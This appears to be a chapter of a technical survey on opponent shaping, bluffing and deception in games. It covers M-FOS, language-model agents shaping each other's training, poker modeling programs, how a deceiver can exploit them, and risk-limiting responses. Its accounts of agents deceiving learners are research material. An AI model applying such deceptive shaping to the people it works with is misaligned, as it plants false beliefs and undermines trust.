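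### When shaping is deception

Tit-for-tat shapes a learner without misleading it, because the learner correctly comes to expect cooperation in return for its own. The rule would work at least as well if the player published it, so it is an open incentive by the test from the first section.

A player can openly set incentives that are harsh for its opponent. In 2012, Press and Dyson described *extortion* strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which tie the two players' average payoffs together so that the extortioner gets the larger share of any improvement. The other player still earns most by cooperating, even if it fully understands the strategy. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy before each episode and played close to a best response to it, so the opponent had no false prediction about the coming episode. M-FOS learned something close to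 extortion and averaged −0.71.

Against the naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51, which is 0.49 points above the −1 that mutual cooperation yields. Against the opponent that could see what was coming, its margin was 0.29 points, so it kept more than half of its advantage. The other 0.2 points have two possible sources, which the experiment does not separate. The naive learner falsely predicted that M-FOS would keep a policy it was about to drop, and the learner's small steps also left it short of a best response to the policy it had seen.

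M-FOS received no reward for creating false beliefs, so whether its switching counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intent. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), uses a definition that doesn't require it. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to gain. M-FOS's switch to defection fits if the naive learner's assumption that policies stay fixed counts as a belief. Tit-for-tat and open extortion don't fit, because neither leads the other player to a false belief.

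*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, but that two M-FOS agents learn to reciprocate when they train against each other. To produce this reciprocity, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

### Recent shaping methods and language models

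Some newer methods build reciprocity into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one from 2025 called *Advantage Alignment*. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. The method takes the agent's own advantage and adds the discounted sum of its past advantages multiplied by the other player's current advantage. This makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that help the other player if the interaction has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the other player if it has gone badly. Another player that knew this rule would have good reason to treat the agent well. The method also works with more than two players and when each player sees only part of the situation.

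Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether language models can shape one another's learning. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, played simple repeated games by writing one letter per move. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the first copy's training. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome.

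Two naive copies playing each other ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper steered its opponent into outcomes that the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In two games where the players had more to gain together, it led both to a better result. The models were small and did no written reasoning before they moved. The opponent also learned by retraining between episodes, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a shaper could steer a model that adapts only to the text in its context.

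*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) connects opponent shaping with the manipulation of beliefs about roles. The agent predicts how its actions would change the opponent's beliefs over several Bayesian updates, and adjusts its policy according to the reward those changes would bring. It receives no bonus for deception, so the game's rewards determine whether it makes its intentions clear, hides them or confuses the opponent. The method could improve play in controlled games where the players' interests partly conflict. In richer hidden-role games, its performance depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated future rewards and on the scale of the belief-based adjustments.

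## Bluffing against poker programs that model their opponents

A poker program that models its opponent sees every bet but often never sees the cards behind it. A bet on a worthless hand looks the same as a bet on a strong one, and the program has to estimate how often its opponent makes each. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, considers both deception and opponent modeling indispensable to high-level play.

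### What the program can observe

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five public cards follow over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the *pot* (the money both have put in so far), call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. A player who faces no bet can also check (pass). If a player folds, the hand ends and their private cards stay secret. Otherwise, the players show their cards in a *showdown* and the better hand wins.

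A poker strategy gives the probability of each action for every private hand a player might hold, so a modeler that counted an opponent's actions, as it could in rock-paper-scissors, would need separate counters for each hand. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* points out that when the opponent's cards stay hidden, the modeler doesn't know which counter to increase.

Folds are hard to interpret for the same reason. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006), in *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*, note that an opponent who folds may have had a hopeless hand, wisely given up a strong hand that was losing, or thrown away the winning hand. They also wanted their program to learn within 100 hands, because matches against people are short.

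### Counting bets and searching ahead

Their 2004 program, Vexbot, counts how often the opponent folded, called or raised after each sequence of bets. For sequences that ended in a showdown, it also keeps a histogram of the opponent's hand strength.

To choose an action, Vexbot searches every way the rest of the hand could go. It weights each branch at the opponent's turns by the counted frequencies, and estimates its chance of winning a showdown from the histogram. At its own turns, it takes the branch with the highest average payoff. Billings and colleagues also describe a version that randomizes its own actions, because always taking the best branch could make the program predictable. Vexbot gradually gives old observations less weight, since opponents change their style.

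In one of their examples, the pot holds 4 small bets on the last round. Vexbot bets 2 more and the opponent raises. In the histogram for this betting sequence, the opponent has a very weak hand 20 percent of the time and a strong one 80 percent of the time. If Vexbot folds, it loses the 4 small bets it has put in. If it calls, the pot grows to 12, half of it Vexbot's own money, so its average result is 12*p* − 6, where *p* is its chance of winning. A medium hand beats only the bluffs, so *p* is 0.2 and the average is −3.6. Vexbot calls because this is a smaller loss than folding.

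That decision can depend on a single showdown. Calling is better than folding only if bluffs make up more than a sixth of the raises. Suppose the histogram contains ten showdowns, two of them bluffs. Without one of those bluffs, the share would be one in nine, and Vexbot would fold every medium hand. A deceiver that held back a bluff or two in this situation could then raise with worthless cards and take the pot.

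Billings and colleagues report that Vexbot convincingly defeated PsOpti, the previous best program, which played an approximate equilibrium strategy. They knew that a rock-paper-scissors opponent who had played rock 100 times might be setting a trap for the 101st round, but thought that a player trying to exploit its opponent would normally accept this small risk. The risk is much larger if the opponent repeats rock to mislead a program that tracks its moves, rather than out of habit.

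### Weighing whole strategies

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, compare complete strategies instead of keeping separate counts. Let β be a candidate strategy for the opponent, *D* the opponent's private cards and *Bᵢ* its *i*th action in a hand. After a record of hands, the probability of β is proportional to

P(β) × ∏ over showdowns [ ∏ᵢ β(*Bᵢ* | *D*) ] × ∏ over folded hands [ Σ over possible *D* of ∏ᵢ β(*Bᵢ* | *D*) ].

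When a hand ends in a showdown, the modeler multiplies the probabilities of the opponent's actions given the cards it showed. When a hand ends in a fold, the modeler does this for all the cards the opponent could have held and adds the results. The opponent's betting therefore provides some evidence even when its cards stay hidden. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have strong or weak cards, and it bets and wins without a showdown. A strategy that bets only strong cards would bet half the time, while one that bets everything would always bet, so the observation doubles the odds of the second strategy relative to the first.

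The modeler can best-respond to all the candidates at once, weighted by the resulting probabilities (the *Bayesian best response*), to the most probable candidate, or to one drawn at random according to those probabilities.

Southey and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small game they devised for research. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, one public card follows, and there are two rounds of betting. The modeler drew 1,000 candidate strategies at random before each 200-hand match, and one of them usually dominated the rest within 20 hands. Against opponents drawn from the same distribution, all three responses won more than a version of Vexbot built for Leduc. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this was the most favorable test for the Bayesian players.

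Vexbot also did slightly worse than the Bayesian players against an equilibrium opponent. After a few showdowns, it could infer that its opponent always had a winning hand in some situation and then fold there nearly every time. Folding kept it from seeing the cards that would have corrected the mistake. A deceptive opponent could deliberately cause the same mistake, which arose by chance here.

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes. Southey and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they postpone dealing with opponents that learn, and with how to deceive them, until they are confident they can handle fixed opponents.

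### Misjudging opponents who never change

Ganzfried argued in 2025 that even fixed opponents remain a problem. He calls a modeling method *consistent* if its model approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as the number of rounds grows, regardless of which candidate strategies the method drew. He uses rock-paper-scissors to prove that the Bayesian best response with a limited list of candidates is not consistent.

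Suppose an opponent plays rock 80 percent of the time, and the three candidates play it 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The model is always a weighted average of the candidates, so its estimate for rock never exceeds 50 percent, however long the match lasts.

It also doesn't help if the right average of the candidates equals the true strategy, because Bayesian inference still settles on a single candidate. The player in the first section misjudged an opponent that mixed evenly, even though the player's three candidates average exactly to the even mix. If the opponent plays each action equally often for 300 rounds, the odds already favor the leading candidate over the runner-up by more than 600 to 1.

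Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. With suitable starting assumptions, this is a convex optimization problem, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. He tested it in Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and a player may bet $1 in the only betting round. Each method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. The older methods used ten candidate strategies per match.

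| Method | Average winnings per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | $0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | $0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | $0.557 |
| Response to one randomly drawn candidate | $0.547 |
| Response to the most probable candidate | $0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy | $0.173 |

The Bayesian best response still earned 97 percent of the maximum, so its inconsistency reduced its winnings only slightly here. The reduction could be greater in a larger game, where ten or even 1,000 candidates cover a much smaller share of the ways an opponent might play.

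Ganzfried's guarantee holds only if the opponent keeps to one strategy, which a deceiver doesn't do, and the modeler keeps making moves that reveal enough about that strategy. A best response to the current model may not include such moves.

### A last-round bet, worked through

A game with a single bet shows how a deceiver can exploit hidden cards. The pot holds 1, and one player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a sure loser. The other player, the modeler, can't tell which until the cards are shown. The bettor may bet 1 or check. After a check, the players show their cards. After a bet, the modeler can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by adding 1, which leads to a showdown.

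In equilibrium, the bettor bets all its winners and half its losers. One bet in three is then a bluff. A call risks 1 to win 2, so the modeler does equally well by calling and folding. The modeler calls half the time, which makes a bluff break even, because it wins 1 as often as it loses 1. The bettor's averages per hand, counting the pot as a prize, are as follows:

| Bettor's plan | Modeler calls half the time | Modeler always folds | Modeler always calls |
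|---|---|---|---|
| Bet winners only | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bet winners and half the losers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bet every hand | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the modeler starts with equilibrium play while it collects data, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's program did. If the deceiver bets only its winning hands ("honest betting"), it still averages 0.75. It therefore gives up nothing during the teaching phase, unlike the deceiver in the first section, who folded every hand.

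Every bet the modeler calls turns out to be a winning hand, so its best response is to fold to every bet. This would limit an honest bettor to an average of 0.5 per hand, but the deceiver now bets every hand and averages 1. Because every hand ends in a fold, the modeler no longer sees the deceiver's cards, and the only sign of the change is that the betting rate has risen from 50 to 100 percent.

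If the modeler notices this and starts to call every bet, betting every hand earns the deceiver only 0.5. The deceiver then goes back to honest betting and averages 1 again, because the modeler now calls whenever the deceiver bets a winning hand.

An equilibrium bluff works even if the opponent has an accurate model of the bettor. The bettor in the middle row could announce that it bluffs with half its losing hands and still average 0.75 a hand, so its bluffs are not deceptive by the test from the first section. The deceiver makes an extra 0.25 a hand because its opponent has a false estimate of its strategy.

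### How long the bluffing lasts

How quickly the modeler corrects itself depends on what evidence it uses. Suppose the deceiver bets honestly for 100 hands and then bets every hand, and that winning and losing hands come up at their average rates. The modeler works from the fact that half the hands are winners and the assumption that the bettor always bets them. It begins to call when it estimates that more than a third of bets are bluffs, which means a betting rate above 75 percent.

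| Evidence the modeler uses | Hands before it begins to call |
|---|---|
| Betting rate over the last 20 hands | about 10 |
| Betting rate over the whole match | about 100 |
| All hands, by Bayesian inference about a fixed bluffing rate | about 125 |
| Only cards shown after a called bet | never |

Like Vexbot, the modeler in the last row has stopped calling, so it gets no new evidence. The Bayesian modeler starts with every bluffing rate equally likely and uses the most information, but it is slower than the one that only tracks the betting rate. It called about 25 bets during the teaching phase, and the opponent had the winning hand each time. Because it assumes that the opponent never changes, it keeps counting those showdowns as evidence against bluffing.

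A short memory shortens each deception, but it doesn't stop a deceiver that knows the modeler's rule. Such a deceiver bets every hand when the modeler is about to fold and only its winning hands when the modeler is about to call, so its expected gain is 1 on every hand. Against a modeler that tracks the betting rate over the whole match, the deceiver's rate settles near 75 percent, the same as an equilibrium bettor's. But an equilibrium bettor would be bluffing in a third of the called bets, and the deceiver in none. No fixed strategy in this game fits a betting rate of 75 percent with no bluff ever shown, because half the hands are losers.

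The modeler can also call some bets to see the bettor's cards. If it calls one bet in ten where folding is best under its model, it gives up 0.05 a hand against an honest bettor, a fifth of what it gains by folding. Against a bettor that bets every hand, it sees a bluff about once every 20 hands. These calls provide the continuing information that Ganzfried's guarantee requires.

In real poker, the change would be harder to detect. Most hands are neither sure winners nor sure losers, and the modeler has no baseline for how often an honest opponent should have a strong hand after a particular sequence of bets. An opponent who bets several hands in a row may just have been dealt good cards. Any one situation on the last round also comes up rarely, so the modeler has few hands to compare.

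### Programs that learn to exploit

Recent programs use a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind large language models, instead of a counting rule or a list of candidate strategies. It is trained beforehand against many opponents to read the record of past hands and adjust its play, and its weights stay fixed during a match.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built a program that models its opponents in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. One part of its neural network summarizes each finished hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the opponent. They trained the program by reinforcement learning against three groups of opponents. The first was its own strongest past versions. The second was hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds. The third was other past versions of the program, whose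 weaknesses nobody had designed.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the trained network against the weak players from training and against unfamiliar ones. They also ran it with the record of past hands blanked out, to measure what the record contributed. The figures are average winnings per hand.

| | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, unfamiliar | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the record | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
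| Record blanked out | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

About half of the program's winnings in Leduc poker came from reading past hands. This advantage carried over to unfamiliar players, although a perfect best response would have averaged about 1.5 against the familiar group and 1.9 against the unfamiliar one. In Leduc, the program nearly broke even against an equilibrium player.

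*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses equilibrium play more directly. Caen and colleagues made 50 training opponents by taking an equilibrium strategy for Leduc and shifting its probabilities toward a habit, such as calling or raising too much. The program started from a network that already imitated equilibrium play, and its training had two phases.

In the first phase, the program played the equilibrium strategy, except for a random action 15 percent of the time, while part of the network learned to predict the opponent's actions. The random actions let it see how opponents respond to moves that equilibrium play would rarely make. In the second phase, the program played its own policy and learned from two targets, the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium target was

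λ(ε) = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an equilibrium opponent, the weight is 0.35. At an exploitability of 0.20 it is 0.175, and from 0.40 upward it is zero, so the program trains only toward the best response.

On 12 new opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from one opponent that raised recklessly, against which StratFormer gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is 0.041. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against two opponents. It did 0.171 worse against a player who called somewhat too often, apparently because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded, and 0.050 worse against an equilibrium player. In a shorter test, a version without separate phases and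 with no pull toward equilibrium lost about twice as much to the equilibrium opponent, and a version with a constant weight of 0.5 gained nothing from weak players.

### What the tests leave out

Neither paper tests its program against an opponent that changes its play to deceive. Murgoci and colleagues say they did not measure performance against changing opponents. Their list of unfamiliar Kuhn players includes one that alternates between an aggressive style and constant folding every 50 hands, but it follows a schedule and ignores what the program has learned. Some training opponents could react to past hands because they were earlier versions of the program, so the program may have had some practice with opponents that adapt. Caen and colleagues leave players who shift strategy during a match to future work.

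The results against equilibrium players don't fill this gap. In the betting example, an equilibrium bettor averages 0.75 whether the modeler always folds or plays its own equilibrium strategy. Constant folding would therefore look perfectly safe in a test against that bettor, even though a bettor who bet every hand would average 1 against it.

StratFormer's weight λ is not a safeguard during play either, because it shaped the network in training, when the program's designers knew each opponent's true exploitability. In a match, the network has only the record of play, and it has learned to stray furthest from equilibrium against opponents that look weakest. A deceiver would therefore want to look weak without losing much. That may be possible, since one of the test opponents, a cautious player who seldom raised, broke even against StratFormer despite being exploitable enough for λ to be zero.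 The program's input also includes a running tally of the opponent's actions since the first hand, which responds slowly to a change after a long teaching phase.

These concerns don't show that either program would fall for a deceiver. A direct test would freeze the trained program and train an opponent to maximize its own total winnings over a whole match against it, as M-FOS did against simpler learners. A later section describes a more limited test in Leduc hold'em, in which an opponent sets up a decoy and then exploits the response. Restricted responses, which the next section explains, limit the damage even if the program doesn't recognize the deceiver.

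### Language models in bluffing games

Several groups have built game-playing programs from large language models that reason in words about what their opponent is likely to do, but their estimates are unstable. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Leduc hold'em, a language model's estimates of the probability of an opponent's move could range from 10 to 90 percent in the same situation.

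Their system, SAGE, gives the language model more structure without retraining it. At each decision, the prompt includes the equilibrium strategy's recommendation and the probability that the opponent belongs to each of several styles. The model may depart from the recommendation if the opponent's style justifies it. SAGE also looks up similar past situations and suggests possibilities that the model may have overlooked.

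Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in 60-game matches of Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice (players make and challenge claims about hidden dice) and Goofspiel (players bid cards for prizes). Against six styles of opponent in Leduc, SAGE averaged 1.139 chips per game, compared with 0.914 for an equilibrium program and 0.778 for the language model alone. A single hand can swing by more than ten chips, so chance could explain these differences. In Liar's Dice, SAGE averaged 0.494, the equilibrium program 0.367 and the language model alone 0.217.

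SAGE did worse against some other language-model players. In Leduc, it lost an average of 2.967 chips per game to a language model that received only the equilibrium recommendation, and 1.650 chips to Hypothetical Minds, an earlier system that forms and revises hypotheses about its opponent. An equilibrium strategy would at least break even on average against both, because the players swapped seats halfway through.

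Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style partway through a match. In Leduc, one opponent switched from tight, aggressive play to calling almost everything. SAGE won 4 chips before the switch and 19 after it, but the equilibrium program and the plain language model also did better after the switch, so the new style was probably just easier to beat. The opponents changed style on a schedule rather than in response to SAGE's predictions about their play.

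A deceiver could exploit how SAGE estimates an opponent's style by switching styles during a match. SAGE combines a belief based on the whole match, weighted at 85 percent, with one based on the last ten games, weighted at 15 percent. If the whole-match belief still pointed entirely to the old style and the ten-game belief entirely to the new one, SAGE would give the new style a probability of only 15 percent.

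The language model may also act on very weak evidence. In one Leduc hand, SAGE held a jack with a king on the table, and the equilibrium strategy was to check 99.3 percent of the time. The model bluffed instead, because SAGE rated its opponent as most likely a very cautious player who folds too often. It gave that style a probability of 17.6 percent, only slightly above the 16.7 percent that each of six equally likely styles would have. The bluff won the pot, but a deceiver could fold a few early hands to invite more such bluffs, then call them with a strong hand.

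## Responses that limit the cost of a wrong model

A deceiver gains most against a modeler that plays a best response, because a best response makes no allowance for the model being wrong. The modeler can instead limit how much it could lose if the model is wrong, and choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff within that limit. It doesn't need to know what a deceiver might do, since the limit holds whatever caused the error.

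McCracken and Bowling call a strategy *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε, so that it averages at least the game value minus ε against any opponent. The *ε-safe best response* is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. It is an equilibrium strategy when ε is zero and the ordinary best response when ε is large enough.

### Getting more from the same risk

Suppose the model from the first section predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points a round if the model is right, but could lose as much as 1 point a round if it is wrong. A modeler willing to risk only 0.1 points a round could play paper with probability 0.1 and otherwise choose among the three moves with equal probability. This divides both the gain and the risk by ten, but another strategy gains twice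 as much at the same risk.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One tenth paper, nine tenths even mix | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.1-safe best response | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The simple mixture leaves part of its allowance unused, because it loses 0.1 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors but breaks even against one who always plays paper. The better strategy takes probability only from scissors, the worst action against this model, and loses 0.1 a round to either opponent.

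No strategy that risks losing at most 0.1 can gain more than 0.05 against the model. The modeler's average gain against the model is a quarter of the difference between its probabilities of paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays scissors wins, on average, the modeler's probability of paper minus its probability of rock, and one who always plays paper wins the probability of rock minus that of scissors. These two amounts add up to the difference between paper and scissors. If neither can exceed 0.1, that difference cannot exceed 0.2, so the gain cannot exceed 0.05.

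Similar reasoning gives the whole *frontier*, the largest possible gain at each level of risk. Up to a risk of one third, the gain is half the risk. At a risk of one third, the modeler plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and scissors never, and gains 0.167. To gain more, it has to start replacing rock with paper, and each further point of risk adds only an eighth of a point. The modeler can therefore get two thirds of the full gain by taking a third of the full risk.

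### The restricted Nash response

Searching the ε-safe strategies directly is too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) instead compute an equilibrium of a modified game. Before each hand, a random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise lets it play however it likes. The modeler never sees the result of the draw. The modeler's equilibrium strategy in this game is the *restricted Nash response* to the model, or restricted response for short.

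In a zero-sum game, a free opponent does as much damage as it can. The modeler's strategy therefore maximizes

*p* × (payoff against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff in the worst case).

The number *p* represents how much the modeler trusts the model. When *p* is 0, the modeler plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and when *p* is 1, it plays a best response to the model.

In the example, the modeler plays the even mix when *p* is below two thirds, because the opponent can then avoid rock often enough, when it is free, to bring its overall frequencies back to one third each, which leaves nothing to exploit. Between two thirds and eight ninths, the modeler plays paper two thirds of the time and rock the rest. Above eight ninths, it always plays paper.

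At exactly two thirds, every strategy on the first part of the frontier does equally well in the modified game, including the response with a risk of 0.1, which the jumps seem to skip. The modeler can produce that response by playing the even mix with probability 0.7 and the one-third rock, two-thirds paper strategy with probability 0.3.

Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted response is an ε-safe best response, where ε is its own exploitability. The free opponent holds the restricted response to its worst case, the game value minus ε. Any other ε-safe strategy earns at least that much against the same free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game overall, and the restricted response would not be an equilibrium strategy there. A programmer can therefore find responses along the frontier by trying different values of *p*, without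 searching the ε-safe strategies.

The formula also limits the risk in proportion to the expected gain. The modeler could always play an equilibrium strategy of the original game, which earns at least the game value against both the model and the free opponent. A restricted response must do at least as well in the modified game, so *p* times its gain against the model is at least (1 − *p*) times its exploitability. With *p* at 0.75, the modeler risks at most three times what it expects to gain. A program can keep *p* fixed or schedule it from live data, as *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) does with a method explained in a later section.

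### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game was too large to solve, so they grouped similar hands and computed strategies for the smaller game. They modeled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each played against a program that called or raised at random. For each model they computed a best response and a restricted response, and chose *p* so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand.

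The next table shows four of the seven programs. The last two columns give each response's average result against the other six programs and an equilibrium program, none of which it was built to play against.

| Modeled program | Equilibrium program wins | Best response wins | Restricted response wins | Best response against the others | Restricted response against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
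| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −167 | 37 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −30 | 50 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −318 | 11 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −472 | 7 |

The best responses won heavily against the programs they were designed to beat but usually lost to other programs. A60, a failed attempt at an exploitative program, was so weak that the best response to it won more than 2,000 millibets a hand. Yet every best response to a different program lost to A60.

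A restricted response gives up some of its winnings against the opponent it was built to beat, but avoids most of the losses against other opponents. It still does worse than the equilibrium program when the model is wrong. The equilibrium program averaged between 51 and 59 millibets a hand against the same groups of other opponents, and the restricted responses to all seven modeled programs fell short of it by between about 2 and 47.

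Restricted responses are also less affected by small errors in the opponent model. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program and differ only in how long their designers ran the equilibrium calculation. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239.

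In another test, a bandit algorithm chose among responses to four of the programs in 1,000-hand matches. Against two competition programs that Johanson and colleagues had not modeled, the algorithm won more than the equilibrium program did when choosing among restricted responses, but did poorly when choosing among best responses.

None of these opponents played deceptively, but the limit on exploitability also applies to opponents that do. In poker, the limit is exact only for the simplified game, because a strategy may be more exploitable when the opponent can use distinctions that the simplified game leaves out.

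Limiting risk can also help a modeler keep gathering evidence. In the betting game of the previous section, a modeler that always folded had an exploitability of 0.25 and never saw the deceiver's bluffs. To reduce its exploitability to 0.1, it has to call 30 percent of bets. Its gain against an honest bettor then falls from 0.25 to 0.1 a hand, but against a deceiver that bets every hand, it sees a bluff about once every seven hands.

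*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies games in which folded hands stay hidden. The program starts from a strategy with a known worst-case value. Every later strategy, including any it plays only to see more of the opponent's cards, can have a worst case at most a fixed amount below that value. Wrong guesses about the opponent can reduce what the program wins from a weak player, but they can't lower its worst case beyond that limit.

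### Setting *p* by the amount of data

Using a single value of *p* assumes that every prediction in the model is equally reliable. But a poker program may see an opponent's first action thousands of times and its reply to a rare sequence of raises once or never. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows three ways this weakens restricted responses.

The first is overfitting. As *p* rose, the responses won more against the model but eventually did much worse against the real opponent. The second is the need for a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. The third is sensitivity to where the data came from. A million games of the opponent playing itself were useless because the opponent never entered large parts of the game. In situations without data, the model defaulted to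 predicting a call.

Their *data biased response* is computed as if, at each of the opponent's decision points, the opponent follows the model with a probability that depends on how often the modeler has seen it act there, and is otherwise free to choose any action. Where there are no observations, the probability is zero, so the modeler prepares for the worst instead of relying on a default assumption.

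Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for setting this probability. The table gives its value as a fraction of *P*max, a maximum that the designer chooses.

| Times observed | 1-Step | 10-Step | 0–10 Linear | 1-Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

They tested the rules in limit hold'em against an overly aggressive player. No response in the simplified game could win more than 28 millibets a hand from this player. The 1-Step rule still overfitted, so the default assumption had not been the only problem. The rule also relied on single observations, which are poor evidence of how often an opponent does something. The other three rules did not overfit even with *P*max at 1. The linear rule gave useful responses with 100 to a million observed games, although with 100 or 1,000 the improvement over equilibrium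 play was very small. It also worked with data from the opponent's games against itself.

After *n* observations, the curve rule sets the probability to *n*/(*s* + *n*), where *s* is a constant. A Bayesian modeler could get the same weighting by adding *s* imaginary observations to the *n* real ones. Johanson and Bowling justify the rule by proving that the data biased response under it does as well as possible if an adversary chooses the contents of the imaginary observations separately at each decision point. If *s* is 1 and there are nine real observations, the adversary controls a tenth of the estimate.

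The number of observations indicates how far chance could have distorted the model, but not whether the opponent was honest. After a deceiver has bet honestly for thousands of hands, the modeler has plenty of data about its betting and will trust the model most. *P*max therefore has to stay below 1 against a deceiver, even where data is plentiful.

### Small losses add up

Capping the loss at 0.1 points a round doesn't cap the total loss over a match. Suppose the modeler from the first section uses the 0.1-safe best response instead of the ordinary one, and the deceiver again plays ten rocks against the even mix, then scissors. Each scissors now wins the deceiver 0.1 points instead of 1. But the modeler takes longer to correct itself, because the safe response favors paper until scissors outnumber rocks. The deceiver wins about 1 point over ten rounds, compared with 5 points over five rounds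 before.

A deceiver who knows the counting rule can keep winning indefinitely. The cautious response is always weighted against the action the deceiver has played most, and it loses 0.1 points per round to either of the others. The deceiver can work out its most-played action before every round and avoid it. Over 1,000 rounds it wins 100 points, a tenth of what it could win against an ordinary best response.

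### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The modeler can limit its total loss by setting its risk according to how the match has gone. Risking past winnings can lose points on average, because the winnings may have been luck, as the first section explained. Suppose the modeler plays the even mix in round 1 of a two-round match. If it wins, it plays paper in round 2, risking the point it just won. Otherwise it plays the even mix again. The modeler wins round 1 with probability one third, whatever the deceiver plays, and after a win the deceiver answers paper with scissors. The modeler averages zero in round 1 and loses a third of a point on average in round 2, so the plan does worse than the game's value of zero.

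The mistake is to treat a lucky win as spendable without setting an equally likely loss against it. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, a paper first presented in 2012, solve the problem by counting expected winnings. After each round, the modeler asks what its mixed strategy would have earned on average against the action the opponent actually took, and ignores what its own random choice happened to earn. It keeps a budget *k*, which starts at zero and changes by

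*k*ₜ₊₁ = *k*ₜ + *u*(σₜ, *a*ₜ) − *v*,

where σₜ is the modeler's strategy in round *t*, *a*ₜ is the opponent's action, *u* is the modeler's average payoff and *v* is the game value. In every round, the modeler must choose a strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the current budget.

The budget never becomes negative, because a strategy with exploitability of at most *k*ₜ cannot earn less than *v* − *k*ₜ. Adding up the budget's changes over the match shows that the modeler's total expected payoff equals the game value times the number of rounds, plus whatever is left in the budget. The modeler's average expected payoff per round is therefore at least the game value, however the opponent plays. This result overturned their 2011 claim.

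The budget can begin to grow only if the opponent makes a mistake against equilibrium play. Jeary and Turrini describe a *gift* as an opponent strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the modeler. The opponent could have earned more against that equilibrium strategy, and in a zero-sum game the modeler receives the difference.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has an extra action, "pass", which gives the modeler a point whatever the modeler plays. The game value is still zero, and passing is a gift. The table follows a deceiver who begins with rock, passes once, and then tries to profit from the false pattern.

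| Round | Budget | Modeler plays | Deceiver plays | Modeler's expected payoff | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | even mix | rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | even mix | rock | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | even mix | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | paper | rock | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | paper | scissors | −1 | 1 |
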